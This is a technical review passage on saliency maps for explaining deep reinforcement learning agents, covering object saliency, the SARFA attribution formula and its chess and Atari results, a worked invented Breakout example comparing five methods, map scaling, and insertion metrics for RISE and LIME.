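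On average, participants were right in 61.0 per cent of the trials, where guessing would give 50. They improved from 56.5 per cent in the first half to 65.5 per cent in the second. The paper also reports an area under the curve of 0.81 for the group's pooled votes, which means that a randomly chosen matching trial received more "match" votes than a randomly chosen non-matching one about 81 per cent of the time. This figure is not directly comparable with individual accuracy, because pooling 40 people's votes cancels out many individual mistakes.

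In the second task, participants watched a clip that stopped just before Pac-Man had to choose a direction. Half then saw three screenshots from the end of the clip, the other half saw the object maps for the same frames, and both groups predicted his next move. Over ten trials, the group with maps predicted 58.0 per cent of the moves correctly and the group with screenshots 56.5 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

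The groups differed more in single trials. The screenshot group did better in one, and the map group in two. In one of those two, Pac-Man could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some dots. Three quarters of the screenshot group expected her to go for the cherry, while 60 per cent of the map group correctly predicted the dots, which were dark in the map. The map corrected a natural but wrong guess about the agent, as a useful explanation should. However, the smallest of the three p-values was 0.007, which misses the 0.005 threshold set by the usual correction for ten comparisons. The statistics support the claim that the maps' usefulness varied between scenes, but are weaker evidence about any particular scene.

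Iyer and colleagues conclude that maps and screenshots were equally helpful, but with about 20 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The map group also couldn't see the walls or tell what the objects were, so a third group with the scores drawn over the screenshots would have been a fairer test of what saliency adds. Nobody in the study saw pixel maps, so the claim that object maps are easier to understand rests on the comparison by eye. Participants also explained Pac-Man's moves in their own words, but the paper gives no figures for how well these explanations matched the maps.

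### Missed objects and impossible frames

If the matcher misses an object, that object gets no score and looks the same on the map as one without influence. In *River Raid*, the matcher misses about one object in eight. It is more likely to miss objects that are half off the screen or overlap others, and these may be the ones that matter. If the agent has object channels, a missed enemy is also absent from part of its input, so the same error can cause a bad move and leave the enemy without a score on the map.

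Even when the matcher works, masking an object may create a frame that the game never produces. *Pong* always has a paddle on the agent's side. If the Q-value drops when the paddle is painted over, the drop may reflect the paddle's importance, or it may be an arbitrary response to a picture unlike anything in training. The same problem affects the high saliency score for Pac-Man herself in the *Ms. Pac-Man* map. Counterfactual states are altered frames meant to show when an agent would act differently. Saulières rejects one without Pac-Man because he finds it unconvincing that the agent "chooses" a direction when Pac-Man isn't there.

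Other removals are more realistic. *Space Invaders* frames constantly lack an alien from the bottom row, and the ball in *Pong* disappears briefly after each point. Removing a dot can still create an impossible frame, because Pac-Man eats every dot she passes and so never leaves a single gap in the middle of an untouched row. Scores for objects that the game itself removes are therefore more trustworthy than scores for objects that are always present, and a map that includes both kinds should distinguish them.

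The emulator's memory stores the positions of moving objects, so reading them from there can avoid missed objects. *Attention Trajectories* does this, and locates static objects, including the score in *Pong*, by their fixed places on the screen. It then sums the pixel saliency for each object instead of removing the object, so its saliency scores come from frames the game produced. A researcher could also change a ghost's stored position and let the emulator draw the new frame. This would avoid having to choose a background colour, and moving the ghost a few steps away would usually look more realistic than deleting it.

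## SARFA: weighting a perturbation by its effect on the chosen action

Puri and colleagues designed SARFA to isolate the agent's preference for the move it chose. Object saliency doesn't do this because it measures the change in only one Q-value, and the blur method's actor score doesn't because it adds up the changes in all the logits. SARFA's scoring formula needs only the Q-values before and after a perturbation, so researchers can use it with a blurred patch, a black square or a chess piece taken off the board.

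### The queen and the pawn

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2020) originally developed Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution (SARFA) for chess. They wanted to know which pieces the program AlphaZero uses to pick a move, but existing methods missed important pieces or highlighted irrelevant ones.

The paper's main example is a position in which Stockfish, a strong chess engine, plays Bb6, moving White's bishop to b6. This traps Black's rook and queen, and a white knight protects the bishop.

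White's queen has no part in this plan, but removing it makes White's position much worse whatever the next move, so the state value and the Q-value of Bb6 both fall. Object saliency and the blur method's critic score therefore mark the queen as important. Puri and colleagues object that these scores are not specific to the chosen move.

Puri and colleagues also object to scores that respond to changes in other moves. Removing a black pawn on c6 makes a different bishop move, Bb4, more attractive, but leaves the Q-value of Bb6 about the same. A score that compares the whole policy before and after the removal marks the pawn as important, although they consider it irrelevant to Bb6.

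### From Q-values to a score

SARFA uses a softmax to turn the Q-values into shares. The specificity term is the fall in the share of the chosen action â when the perturbation changes state s into s′:

$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$$

The relevance term leaves out the chosen action and compares the others with one another. A second softmax, over those actions only, gives their relative shares, P_rem. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence D measures how far these shares move, and is zero if they stay the same:

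$$D = \sum_{a\neq \hat a} P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)}{P_{\text{rem}}(s,a)}, \qquad K = \frac{1}{1+D}$$

K is 1 when the other actions keep their relative shares, and it approaches 0 as D grows. The saliency score is the harmonic mean of the two terms:

$$S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

Puri and colleagues chose the harmonic mean because it is low whenever either term is low. On a set of chess puzzles, it worked better than the ordinary average, the geometric mean, the minimum or either term alone. The ordinary average wrongly gives a score of 0.5 to a piece whose removal changes nothing (Δp = 0 and K = 1), while the harmonic mean gives it 0.

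These invented Q-values for three possible moves reproduce the pattern of the chess example. The squared score applies the blur method's actor formula to the Q-values.

| Piece removed | Q of Bb6, Bb4, third move | Object score | Squared score | Δp | K | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 1, 1 | – | – | – | – | – |
| White knight | 0, 1, 1 | 3 | 4.5 | 0.63 | 1 | 0.77 |
| White queen | −2, −4, −4 | 5 | 37.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
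| Black pawn | 3, 4, 1 | 0 | 4.5 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.59 |

The queen has the highest object and squared scores, but its SARFA score is zero. SARFA handles the pawn less well, ranking it below the knight but still scoring it 0.59, even though removing the pawn leaves the Q-value of Bb6 unchanged.

### How much the relevance term can do

Making Bb4 even better after the pawn's removal raises the pawn's SARFA score to 0.67, as Δp rises towards 0.79 and K cannot fall below 0.59. K has this lower limit because the two alternatives to Bb6 began with equal shares, so D cannot exceed ln 2.

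If the m alternatives start with equal shares, D is at most ln m. The lowest possible K is then 0.48 for the three other actions in *Breakout*, 0.26 in a game with 18 actions and 0.23 for a chess position with 30 other moves. K can go lower if the alternatives start with very unequal shares. Even so, the relevance term K can vary over a wider range in chess than in an Atari game with few actions, so its success in chess may not carry over to such games.

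The harmonic mean further limits the effect of the relevance term. When a perturbation barely changes the chosen action's share, so that Δp is much smaller than K, the score is close to 2Δp and depends almost entirely on the specificity term. For example, a Δp of 0.01 gives a score of 0.0198 if K is 1 and 0.0193 if K is 0.26.

Published versions of the relevance term also differ. The journal article by Huber and colleagues swaps the two distributions in the KL divergence, which removes the upper limit on D and lowers the pawn's score to 0.53. The appendix to their preprint sets K equal to the KL divergence. This would give the knight a score of 0 and the pawn 0.51, the reverse of what Puri and colleagues intended. It is probably a misprint, but anyone who implements SARFA from that appendix will get misleading maps.

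It is also debatable whether the pawn should score low. The numbers in the table would be the same for a Pac-Man example with "left" in place of Bb6, "right" in place of Bb4, and a ghost to the right of Pac-Man in place of the pawn. The ghost does not make "left" a good move, but it is the reason the agent prefers "left" to "right". A viewer who asks why the agent did not go right needs to see the ghost, but the relevance term dims it.

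Another problem is that Atari agents often have actions that do almost the same thing. *Pong*, for example, offers "right" both with and without the fire button. Suppose the button makes no difference in the current frame, both versions have a Q-value of 3, and four other actions have a Q-value of 1. Blurring the ball lowers both versions of "right" to 1. The chosen version's share falls less than it would without a duplicate, and the duplicate's fall also reduces K. The ball scores 0.34, compared with 0.62 if the agent had only one "right". Adding the shares of equivalent actions before computing the score would avoid this.

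### Changes that cancel in the softmax

If a perturbation changes all the Q-values by the same amount, the change cancels in the softmax, so Δp is 0, K is 1 and the score is 0. By design, a SARFA map therefore omits features that affect only the state value, which makes the method unsuitable for finding out what an agent's value estimate depends on.

In *Pac-Man*, for example, the score display shows a lot about how the game is going but is of no use in choosing a direction. Huber and colleagues report that none of the SARFA maps they looked at for this game highlighted the display, whereas all the other methods they tested frequently did.

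The cancellation requires every Q-value to change by the same amount, but an object that affects the state value may change some Q-values more than others. Suppose an object doubles the points at stake, so removing it halves Q-values of 3, 2 and 1 to 1.5, 1 and 0.5. The chosen action's share falls from 0.67 to 0.51, and the object scores 0.27, although the order of the actions stays the same. The lack of a highlight on the *Pac-Man* score display therefore depends on how those agents' Q-values respond to the display, as well as on the formula.

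### The scale of the Q-values

The softmax depends on the differences between Q-values, and these can be tiny, like the best action's average lead of about 0.04 in *Seaquest*. If the best of 18 actions is 0.04 above all the others, its share is

$$\frac{e^{0.04}}{e^{0.04}+17} \approx 0.0577$$

A perturbation that erases the agent's whole preference for its move makes all the shares equal to 1/18, or about 0.0556. Even then, Δp is only about 0.002 and the SARFA score about 0.004.

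Large gaps between Q-values also cause problems. The *Pac-Man* agent tested by Huber and colleagues had Q-values of around 50 in some states, so leads of several points are plausible. If the best of nine actions leads the rest by 10, its share is 0.9996. A perturbation that cuts the lead to 8 lowers the share to 0.9973, so Δp is again about 0.002. The Q-value changes 50 times as much as in the *Seaquest* example, but the score is about the same.

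Scaling each map to its own maximum makes small scores visible, but the relevance term still has almost no effect when Δp is so small.

The scale of the Q-values is partly a matter of convention. Multiplying all the rewards in *Seaquest* by 100 leaves the best policy unchanged but increases the gap from 0.04 to 4. Erasing the preference then lowers the share from 0.76 to 0.06. Dividing the Q-values by a temperature of 0.01 before the softmax would have the same effect. Puri and colleagues include no temperature in their formula, so how strongly SARFA responds depends on the units of the reward.

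The same issue affects the paper's chess maps. Chess engines often express evaluations in hundredths of a pawn, so a one-pawn lead could enter the softmax as 1 or as 100. With two legal moves, the better one would have a share of 0.73 in the first case and practically 1 in the second. The paper does not specify which unit it uses for Stockfish.

### Cases the formula does not cover

Removing an object can also make the chosen action more attractive. A ghost near the path to the left may count against going left, even if the agent goes left to eat the dots there. Without the ghost, the share of "left" rises, so Δp is negative.

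Saliency scores lie between 0 and 1 only when Δp is positive, though Puri and colleagues state this range without that condition. If the perturbation raises the share from 0.3 to 0.8, Δp is −0.5. The harmonic mean is then −6 for K = 0.6, undefined for K = 0.5 and +4 for K = 0.4. The paper gives no rule for negative Δp. A program could set these scores to zero, which would hide the ghost. It could instead show negative Δp in a separate colour, which would reveal that the agent moved left despite the ghost.

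In chess, removing the piece that makes the chosen move also makes that move illegal. The formulas use only moves that are legal both before and after the perturbation, so the chosen move has no share in the perturbed position. Yet one published map, for a queen sacrifice on h7, highlights the queen as well as the rook and bishop that complete the checkmate. Some extra rule must produce the queen's score, perhaps one that gives an illegal move a share of zero. Atari agents do not have this problem because their networks give an output for every action in every frame.

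SARFA also cannot mark empty space. In chess, a rook move may be good because a file is empty, but an empty file contains no piece to remove. Puri and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest adding pieces as a future extension. In Atari games, blurring avoids the problem only for narrow gaps. It smears neighbouring bricks into a *Breakout* tunnel, so the tunnel can receive a score, but a wide black area looks the same after blurring.

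The paper lists two more limitations, both shared with object saliency. SARFA scores each feature separately, and its perturbations may create impossible states. For this reason, Puri and colleagues never remove a king in chess.

### Measured results from chess

In chess, Puri and colleagues perturbed a position by removing one piece at a time. The maps they compared score these same perturbations with different formulas. They showed 40 fairly strong players, rated between 1600 and 2000 Elo, 15 puzzles that each had one correct move. Each puzzle came either without a map or with a map from one of three formulas.

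| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| Blur-type score | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
| Object-type score | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

Players shown the object-type maps solved less than half as many puzzles as players shown no map, and took 25 seconds longer on average. These results contradict the paper's description of the maps as "marginally better than showing no saliency maps".

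According to the introduction, SARFA improves accuracy by nearly 25 per cent and reduces the time by 31 per cent compared with existing approaches. These figures do not match the results either. Accuracy was about 32 percentage points higher, and the time about 6 per cent shorter, than with the blur-type maps, the better of the two earlier kinds.

The paper reports no significance test and does not state how many answers each condition received. If the 600 answers were split evenly, each condition would have 150, and the 16-point gap between SARFA and no map would be nearly three standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. This calculation treats the answers as independent, but each player answered several puzzles, and some puzzles were presumably harder than others.

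A good map in this study works as a hint, helping a player find the winning move by highlighting the pieces involved in the move Stockfish has found. SARFA's maps were useful hints, but the other maps were often misleading, probably because they drew attention to the wrong pieces. The players were not asked to explain or predict what Stockfish would do.

Puri and colleagues also compared the maps with human judgement. For 100 puzzles, three experts rated above 2200 marked the pieces that mattered for the correct move, and a piece counted as important if most of them marked it. SARFA reached an area under the curve of 0.92, so an important piece outscored an unimportant one about 92 per cent of the time. The blur-type and object-type scores did worse.

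Huber and colleagues point out that this comparison measures agreement with human reasoning, not fidelity to the agent's. Stockfish searches through many continuations, and its evaluation may depend on pieces that no expert would mention. A map that faithfully marked those pieces would lose points.

Puri and colleagues tested robustness by removing a random piece that the experts had considered unimportant and, in a separate test, one that SARFA had scored as unimportant. The area under the curve remained 0.92 in both tests. This is reassuring, but the maps of individual positions could still have changed, with some improving and others getting worse. Comparing each remaining piece's score before and after the removal would have tested this directly.

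The chess examples also show that SARFA can produce different maps for different actions in the same state. One example compares the maps for Stockfish's three best moves in a position. Only the map for the queen move to d4 highlights a pawn on g7, which the queen would protect. Grad-CAM did not produce such differences between actions for the Atari agents of Rosynski and colleagues.

### The Atari frames

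For Atari, Puri and colleagues show example frames from *Breakout*, *Pong* and *Space Invaders*. They took the trained A3C agents, the blur and the frames from code that Greydanus and colleagues had published. They judge that SARFA marks regions more precisely, while the original blur maps also highlight several regions irrelevant to the chosen action. They do not support either claim with measurements or explain how they know which regions are irrelevant.

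Puri and colleagues also do not specify what they used as Q-values. They write that SARFA needs only the agent's Q-values, but the agents of Greydanus and colleagues output logits and a state value instead.

The logits would be the natural substitute for the Q-values. SARFA's first softmax would then produce the agent's actual action probabilities, and the arbitrary scale of the Q-values would no longer be a problem, because the agent learned its logits for use in this softmax. Substituting the action probabilities instead would apply a softmax twice, which compresses the differences between actions. For example, if a perturbation in *Breakout*, which has four actions, turned a certain choice into a uniformly random one, the specificity term would be 0.75 with logits but only 0.23 with probabilities.

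Even if they used the logits, the sharper maps could have several causes. SARFA ignores changes common to all the logits, which the squared actor score includes. When a blur makes the agent more confident in its move, SARFA's specificity term, Δp, becomes negative, while the squared score counts the change like any other. If the program sets negative scores to zero, these regions disappear and the map looks more focused, whether or not the regions influenced the agent. Plotting only the signed Δp for the same frames would help separate these effects.

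Huber and colleagues later applied SARFA to DQN agents, which do output Q-values, and found that it was better at identifying the pixels that matter for the advantage than those that matter for the state value. In some tests they replaced the blur with black circles, so some of the SARFA maps in their benchmark were made differently from those of Puri and colleagues.

Atrey and colleagues argue that explanations drawn from saliency maps are often unfalsifiable, and the three Atari examples are open to this criticism. A highlighted alien in *Space Invaders* looks like a plausible target, but so would many other aliens. The hint-pixel agents of Greydanus and colleagues would be a better test, because researchers know which pixels those agents rely on. SARFA should highlight the hint when the hint determines the move, and give it a low score in control agents trained with random hints.

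## One small example under all five methods

The agent in this example is invented. Its Q-values are simple sums, so anyone can see what it depends on, and any disagreement between the maps must come from the methods.

The agent plays a game like *Breakout* and can move left, stay or move right. The frame contains a ball, a score display and a brick wall, represented by the variables b, s and w. Each variable equals 1 when its object is present and 0 when the object is removed.

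$$\begin{aligned} Q(\text{left}) &= 5 - b + 2s - 2w\\ Q(\text{stay}) &= 3 + 2s\\ Q(\text{right}) &= 3 + b + 2s \end{aligned}$$

With all three objects present, the Q-values are 4, 5 and 6, so the agent goes right. The ball raises the Q-value of going right by 1 and lowers that of going left by 1. The wall lowers the Q-value of going left by 2 and doesn't affect the other moves. The score display adds 2 to every Q-value, so it doesn't affect the choice.

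In this example V is the mean of the three Q-values, which is what the value stream outputs in the dueling network of Wang and colleagues. The centred advantage of going right, Ã, is Q(right) minus V:

$$V = \tfrac{11}{3} + 2s - \tfrac23 w, \qquad \tilde A(\text{right}) = -\tfrac23 + b + \tfrac23 w$$

Removing one object at a time gives all the numbers that the perturbation methods need:

| Object removed | Q(left) | Q(stay) | Q(right) | V | Ã(right) |
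|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Ball | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Score display | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Wall | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5.67 | 0.33 |

Removing the ball makes all three moves equally good, and removing the wall makes left tie with right. Removing both raises Q(left) to 7 and lowers Q(right) to 5, so the agent goes left.

### Nine maps of one frame

| Method | Explained output | Ball | Score display | Wall |
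|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian saliency | V | 0 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Jacobian saliency | Ã(right) | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Squared change | All Q-values | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Squared change | V | 0 | 2 | 0.22 |
| LRP | Q(right) | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| LRP | V | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| LRP | Ã(right) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Object saliency | Q(right) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| SARFA | Softmax share of right | 0.48 | 0 | 0.36 |

The score display comes first in six of the nine maps and scores zero in the other three.

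**Jacobian saliency** takes the absolute values of the derivatives, which here are the coefficients in the formulas for V and Ã. The ball's derivative in V is zero because its effects on left and right cancel in the mean.

**Squared change.** This is the scoring formula of Greydanus and colleagues, applied to Q-values as Huber and colleagues do for DQN agents, but with complete removal in place of a blur. Removing the ball changes the three Q-values by +1, 0 and −1, removing the display changes each by −2, and removing the wall changes only Q(left), by +2:

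$$\tfrac12(1+0+1) = 1, \qquad \tfrac12(4+4+4) = 6, \qquad \tfrac12(4+0+0) = 2$$

For V the changes are 0, −2 and +0.67, and half their squares are 0, 2 and 0.22.

The **LRP** calculation uses the z-plus rule and ignores the constants, which act as biases. The ball contributes 1 to Q(right) and the display contributes 2, so the ball receives one third of the output of 6 and the display receives two thirds. In V, the wall's contribution is negative and the ball's is zero, so the display receives all 5 units. In Ã, the ball contributes 1 and the wall contributes 0.67, so the ball receives 0.6 of the output of 1 and the wall receives 0.4.

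**Object saliency.** The scores are the falls in Q(right) after each removal: 6 − 5, 6 − 4 and 6 − 6.

**SARFA.** The specificity term Δp is the drop in the share of "right". The relevance term K is computed from D, the change in the relative shares of "left" and "stay".

| Object removed | Share of right | Δp | Left and stay, relative shares | D | K | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.665 | – | 0.27, 0.73 | – | – | – |
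| Ball | 0.333 | 0.332 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.120 | 0.893 | 0.48 |
| Score display | 0.665 | 0 | 0.27, 0.73 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wall | 0.422 | 0.243 | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.462 | 0.684 | 0.36 |

Puri and colleagues want to dim features like the wall, which affects only a rejected move and whose removal reverses the order of the two rejected moves. But the relevance term hardly changes the map. It lowers the wall's score from 0.39, its value if K were 1, to 0.36, and the ball's score from 0.50 to 0.48.

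### Why the rankings change

The display scores higher than the ball when the explained output includes the state value, and lower when it doesn't. Q(right) includes it, so object saliency and LRP from Q(right) both give the display twice the ball's score. Subtracting V removes the 2 points that the display adds to every move, so its score drops to zero. SARFA's softmax has the same effect.

The squared change over all Q-values exaggerates the display's importance even more, because it counts the same shift of 2 once for every action. If the game had 18 actions and the display raised all their Q-values by 2, its score would be 36. The ball's score would still be 1 if the ball affected only two of them.

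The ball scores zero in every map of V, but this depends on the definition of V. Under a greedy policy, the state value is the largest Q-value, which is 6. Removing the ball lowers it to 5, removing the display lowers it to 4, and removing the wall leaves it at 6. The ball would then rank above the wall, reversing their order under the mean. A map labelled "state value" is therefore ambiguous unless its maker explains which average the network has learned.

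The wall appears in the advantage maps but not in the maps of Q(right). It doesn't change the value of going right, but it lowers the value of going left and therefore the mean. Computing the advantage subtracts that mean, so the wall affects the result.

In the maps of V, the wall's visibility depends on how each method treats signs and sizes. The wall's effect is −0.67 and the display's is +2. The absolute gradient keeps this one-to-three ratio in size but drops the sign. Squaring makes the ratio one to nine, and the z-plus rule discards the wall's negative contribution.

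The wall also scores higher than the ball in the squared map of all Q-values, by 2 to 1. The absolute changes add up to 2 for both objects, but the wall's change falls on a single move, and squaring gives more weight to one large change than to several smaller ones. Subtracting the average change before squaring reduces the display's score to 0, but the wall still scores 1.33 to the ball's 1. This correction removes the state value but doesn't isolate the chosen move, so the map still differs from a map of Ã(right).

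The methods disagree much less once they explain the same output. The gradient of Ã(right) gives 1, 0 and 0.67. Object saliency with the average change subtracted gives the same numbers, and LRP from Ã(right) gives the same proportions. SARFA's proportions are close, at 1, 0 and 0.74. In this example, the choice of output matters more than whether a method uses derivatives, removal or relevance.

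For LRP, however, the output has to be a single unit that combines the weights. If the calculation treats Ã(right) as a further layer on top of the Q-values, the result is different. That layer adds two thirds of Q(right) and subtracts a third of each other Q-value. Under the z-plus rule, the subtracted terms receive nothing, so the whole unit of relevance goes to Q(right) and from there to the ball and the display:

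| Route of the relevance | Ball | Score display | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ã(right) straight to the objects | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Ã(right) through the Q-values | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 |
| V straight to the objects | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| V through the Q-values | 0.67 | 4.33 | 0 |

Propagating relevance through the Q-values makes the display the most relevant object for an advantage that does not depend on it. Both routes conserve total relevance, so checking that the scores add up to the output would not reveal the problem.

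### A ball that saturates

In a linear agent, changing an object slightly has the same effect per unit as removing it. A blur that halves every object halves every change in the Q-values and divides the squared scores by four, but doesn't change their order.

Real blurs weaken some objects more than others. Complete removal gives a small ball a squared score of 1 over all Q-values and a wide wall a score of 2. If a blur removes 90 per cent of the ball but only 20 per cent of the wall, the scores become 0.81 and 0.08. The ball now ranks above the wall because of the objects' shapes, although the agent is the same.

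Many units in a neural network also saturate, meaning that their output stops rising once the input is strong enough. Replacing b with min(1, 3b) in the formulas for Q(left) and Q(right) imitates this. The agent now responds fully to any ball that has at least a third of its normal brightness. With the ball present or absent, the Q-values are the same as before, but the probes no longer agree:

| What happens to the ball | b | min(1, 3b) | Fall in Q(right) |
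|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | – |
| A tiny dimming, as in a derivative | just under 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A blur that halves it | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| A blur that leaves a fifth | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Removal | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The gradient and the score from the blur that halves the ball are both zero. Object saliency still gives 1. SARFA gives 0 with this blur and 0.48 with removal, so its formula cannot make up for a perturbation that is too weak. A blank spot in a blur map may mean that the agent ignores the object or that it still recognises the object through the blur.

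Gradients can also overstate the influence of a faint object. If the ball's brightness b is 0.3, the derivative of Q(right) with respect to b is 3, more than the display's 2, although removing the ball would lower Q(right) by only 0.9. At full brightness, the derivative is zero. Integrated gradients avoid this by adding up the derivatives as b rises from 0 to 1. The derivative is 3 for the first third of that range and zero afterwards, which gives the correct total of 1.

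LRP's result depends on how the network builds the saturated response. Two small networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs) can compute it:

$$\min(1, 3b) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - 3b) = \text{ReLU}(3b) - \text{ReLU}(3b - 1)$$

In the first version, the ReLU is inactive when b is 1, and the ball's whole effect comes from a constant, which the z-plus rule ignores. The display therefore receives all 6 units of relevance from Q(right), and the ball receives none. In the second version, the active units contribute 3 and −2. The z-plus rule keeps only the 3, so the ball receives 3.6 units and the display 2.4. The two networks have the same Q-values for every possible brightness and would play identically, but the first network's LRP map leaves the ball blank, while the second's shows it as the most relevant object.

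### What three numbers leave out

A linear agent has the same gradient map in every frame. The derivative of Q(right) with respect to b is 1 even after the ball has left the screen. Lapuschkin and colleagues compare a linear and a non-linear classifier on a classic data set of iris flowers. The linear one relies on sepal width for every flower, while the non-linear one relies on a combination of sepal width and length that differs from flower to flower. A convolutional network can likewise depend on a car in one frame and ignore it in the next, because its Q-value is a highly non-linear function of the frame, as Iyer and colleagues note.

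The example has no interactions between objects either. Removing the ball and the wall together changes each Q-value by the sum of their separate effects. In a real game, the ball may matter only when the paddle is near it, in which case no list of separate scores describes the agent correctly.

The example also represents each object as a single number with no shape or position, so it cannot reproduce the noise in a pixel gradient, a blur that covers two neighbouring objects at once, or relevance that spreads across a convolutional filter's input patch. It has too few layers to show whether relevance from V and relevance from an advantage become indistinguishable as they pass down through a deep network.

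Removing an object is harmless in this example because the formulas remain valid without it, but this may not hold for a trained network.

The zeros in this example are also cleaner than a trained network would produce. If the display added 2.1 to Q(right) and 2 to the other moves, its derivative in Ã(right) would be 0.07 and its SARFA score 0.04. Both values would be correct, because the display would slightly favour going right, but a reader would have to decide whether such faint marks matter.

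The Q-values of 4, 5 and 6 are also unusually far apart. Multiplying them all by 0.04, which makes the gaps about as small as the average gap in *Seaquest*, reduces the SARFA scores to 0.026, 0 and 0.018. The ranking stays the same, but the ball's highlight is now far too faint to see without rescaling the map.

### Scaling each map to its own maximum

A common way to rescale is to divide each map by its largest score. The brightest object then always has a brightness of 1, however much or little it affects the agent's move.

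Because a non-linear agent can respond differently in another frame, its Q-values there might follow these formulas:

$$\begin{aligned} Q(\text{left}) &= 4.01 - 0.01b + 0.02s - 0.02w\\ Q(\text{stay}) &= 4.98 + 0.02s\\ Q(\text{right}) &= 5.97 + 0.01b + 0.02s \end{aligned}$$

The Q-values are again 4, 5 and 6, but every object has only a hundredth of its former influence. The agent would go right even if all three objects disappeared. Dividing by the maximum nevertheless produces nearly the same pictures:

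| Map | Decisive frame | After scaling | Indifferent frame | After scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of Ã(right) | 1, 0, 0.67 | 1, 0, 0.67 | 0.01, 0, 0.0067 | 1, 0, 0.67 |
| Squared change, all Q-values | 1, 6, 2 | 0.17, 1, 0.33 | 0.0001, 0.0006, 0.0002 | 0.17, 1, 0.33 |
| Object saliency | 1, 2, 0 | 0.5, 1, 0 | 0.01, 0.02, 0 | 0.5, 1, 0 |
| SARFA | 0.48, 0, 0.36 | 1, 0, 0.74 | 0.0057, 0, 0.0024 | 1, 0, 0.43 |

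Each cell lists the scores in the order ball, score display, wall. The squared scores differ by a factor of 10,000 between the two frames, but the scaled maps are identical. In the SARFA maps, the wall is dimmer in the indifferent frame, but the ball is equally bright in both. In a video of such maps, the agent would appear to respond to the ball all the time.

The same scaling distorts comparisons between two maps of one frame. In the decisive frame, the largest derivative is 2 for V and 1 for Ã(right). After scaling, the display in the value map and the ball in the advantage map are equally bright, although the display affects V twice as much as the ball affects Ã(right).

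Some scoring formulas also work only with a particular kind of scaling. Occlusion Sensitivity covers square patches of the frame with a flat colour and scores each patch as 1 minus the chosen action's resulting Q-value. Huber and colleagues point out that in normalised maps this is equivalent to scoring by the fall in the Q-value, because the two scores differ by the same constant for every patch. For Q(right) in the decisive frame, the scores are −4, −3 and −5. Subtracting the smallest score and dividing by the range gives 0.5, 1 and 0, the same as scaled object saliency. Dividing by the largest score, −3, would give 1.33, 1 and 1.67, which reverses the ranking.

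Subtracting the smallest score is misleading when the signs matter. The object scores for the rejected move, left, are −1, 2 and −2. The wall lowers Q(left) as much as the display raises it. After subtraction and division, the scores become 0.25, 1 and 0, so the wall appears to have no influence. Dividing by the largest absolute score and using separate colours for positive and negative scores would keep both objects visible.

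Using one scale for all the frames of a video, or printing the largest score beside each map, would show that the indifferent frame has little to explain. Neither fix works for LRP with the biases left out. Its map of Q(right) is 2, 4 and 0 in both frames even before scaling, because the method divides the whole output of 6 between the ball and the display, however little they contribute. If the constant also received its share, the ball and the display would get 1 and 2 in the decisive frame but only 0.01 and 0.02 in the indifferent one, where the constant would get the other 5.97.

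## What comparisons on trained agents have measured

A trained network cannot be written as three short formulas, so its saliency maps must be tested differently. Huber and colleagues hid a game frame, uncovered its pixels from most to least salient, and recorded how the agent's output recovered. If a map ranks the pixels well, the output should rise early.

One study compared blur saliency and SARFA with three perturbation methods from image classification, using 1,000 frames from each of four games: *Pac-Man* (the study's name for *Ms. Pac-Man*), *Frostbite*, *Breakout* and *Space Invaders*. It trained one DQN agent on each game. DQN plays *Breakout* and *Space Invaders* very well, and *Pac-Man* and *Frostbite* badly.

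### Occlusion, RISE and LIME

Occlusion Sensitivity, which covers one square patch at a time with a flat colour, is object saliency with squares in place of objects.

RISE (randomized input sampling for explanation) hides many parts of the frame at once. Each mask Mᵢ starts as a coarse grid of random ones and zeros, which the program enlarges to the size of the frame and multiplies with the picture I. With N masks, and a probability p that a grid cell stays visible, the score of pixel λ is

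$$S(\lambda) = \frac{1}{pN}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Q(I\odot M_i, a)\,M_i(\lambda)$$

This is roughly the average Q-value of the masked frames in which the pixel was visible.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) divides the frame into superpixels, patches of similar colour. It blacks out random combinations of them and fits a simple model, usually a linear regression, that predicts the agent's output from which superpixels are still visible. Altered frames closer to the original count for more in the fit. Each superpixel's score is its weight in the fitted model. Huber and colleagues tried SLIC, Quickshift and Felzenszwalb as algorithms for drawing the superpixels.

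RISE and LIME can detect objects that have the same effect because they hide several regions together. In the earlier example of two ghosts in a corridor, removing either ghost alone leaves the Q-value at 2, so each scores zero, but removing both raises it to 10. An unweighted regression over the four possible combinations scores each ghost −4, because the Q-value averages 2 when that ghost is present and 6 when it is absent. RISE gives each ghost 2 and an empty part of the maze 4, so the ghosts stand out as the darkest places in the map.

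### Scoring a map by insertion

The insertion metric uncovers 84 pixels at a time, so an 84 by 84 frame takes 84 steps. Huber and colleagues plot the agent's output after each step and use the area under the curve as the map's score. If the horizontal axis has a length of 1, as the size of their scores suggests, the area is roughly an average over the steps. With Iₖ for the frame after k steps, I for the complete frame and n for the number of actions, the two versions of the score are

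$$F_Q \approx \frac{1}{84}\sum_{k=1}^{84}\frac{Q(I_k,a)}{Q(I,a)}, \qquad F_A \approx \frac{1}{84}\sum_{k=1}^{84}\Big(Q(I_k,a)-\frac1n\sum_{a'}Q(I_k,a')\Big)$$

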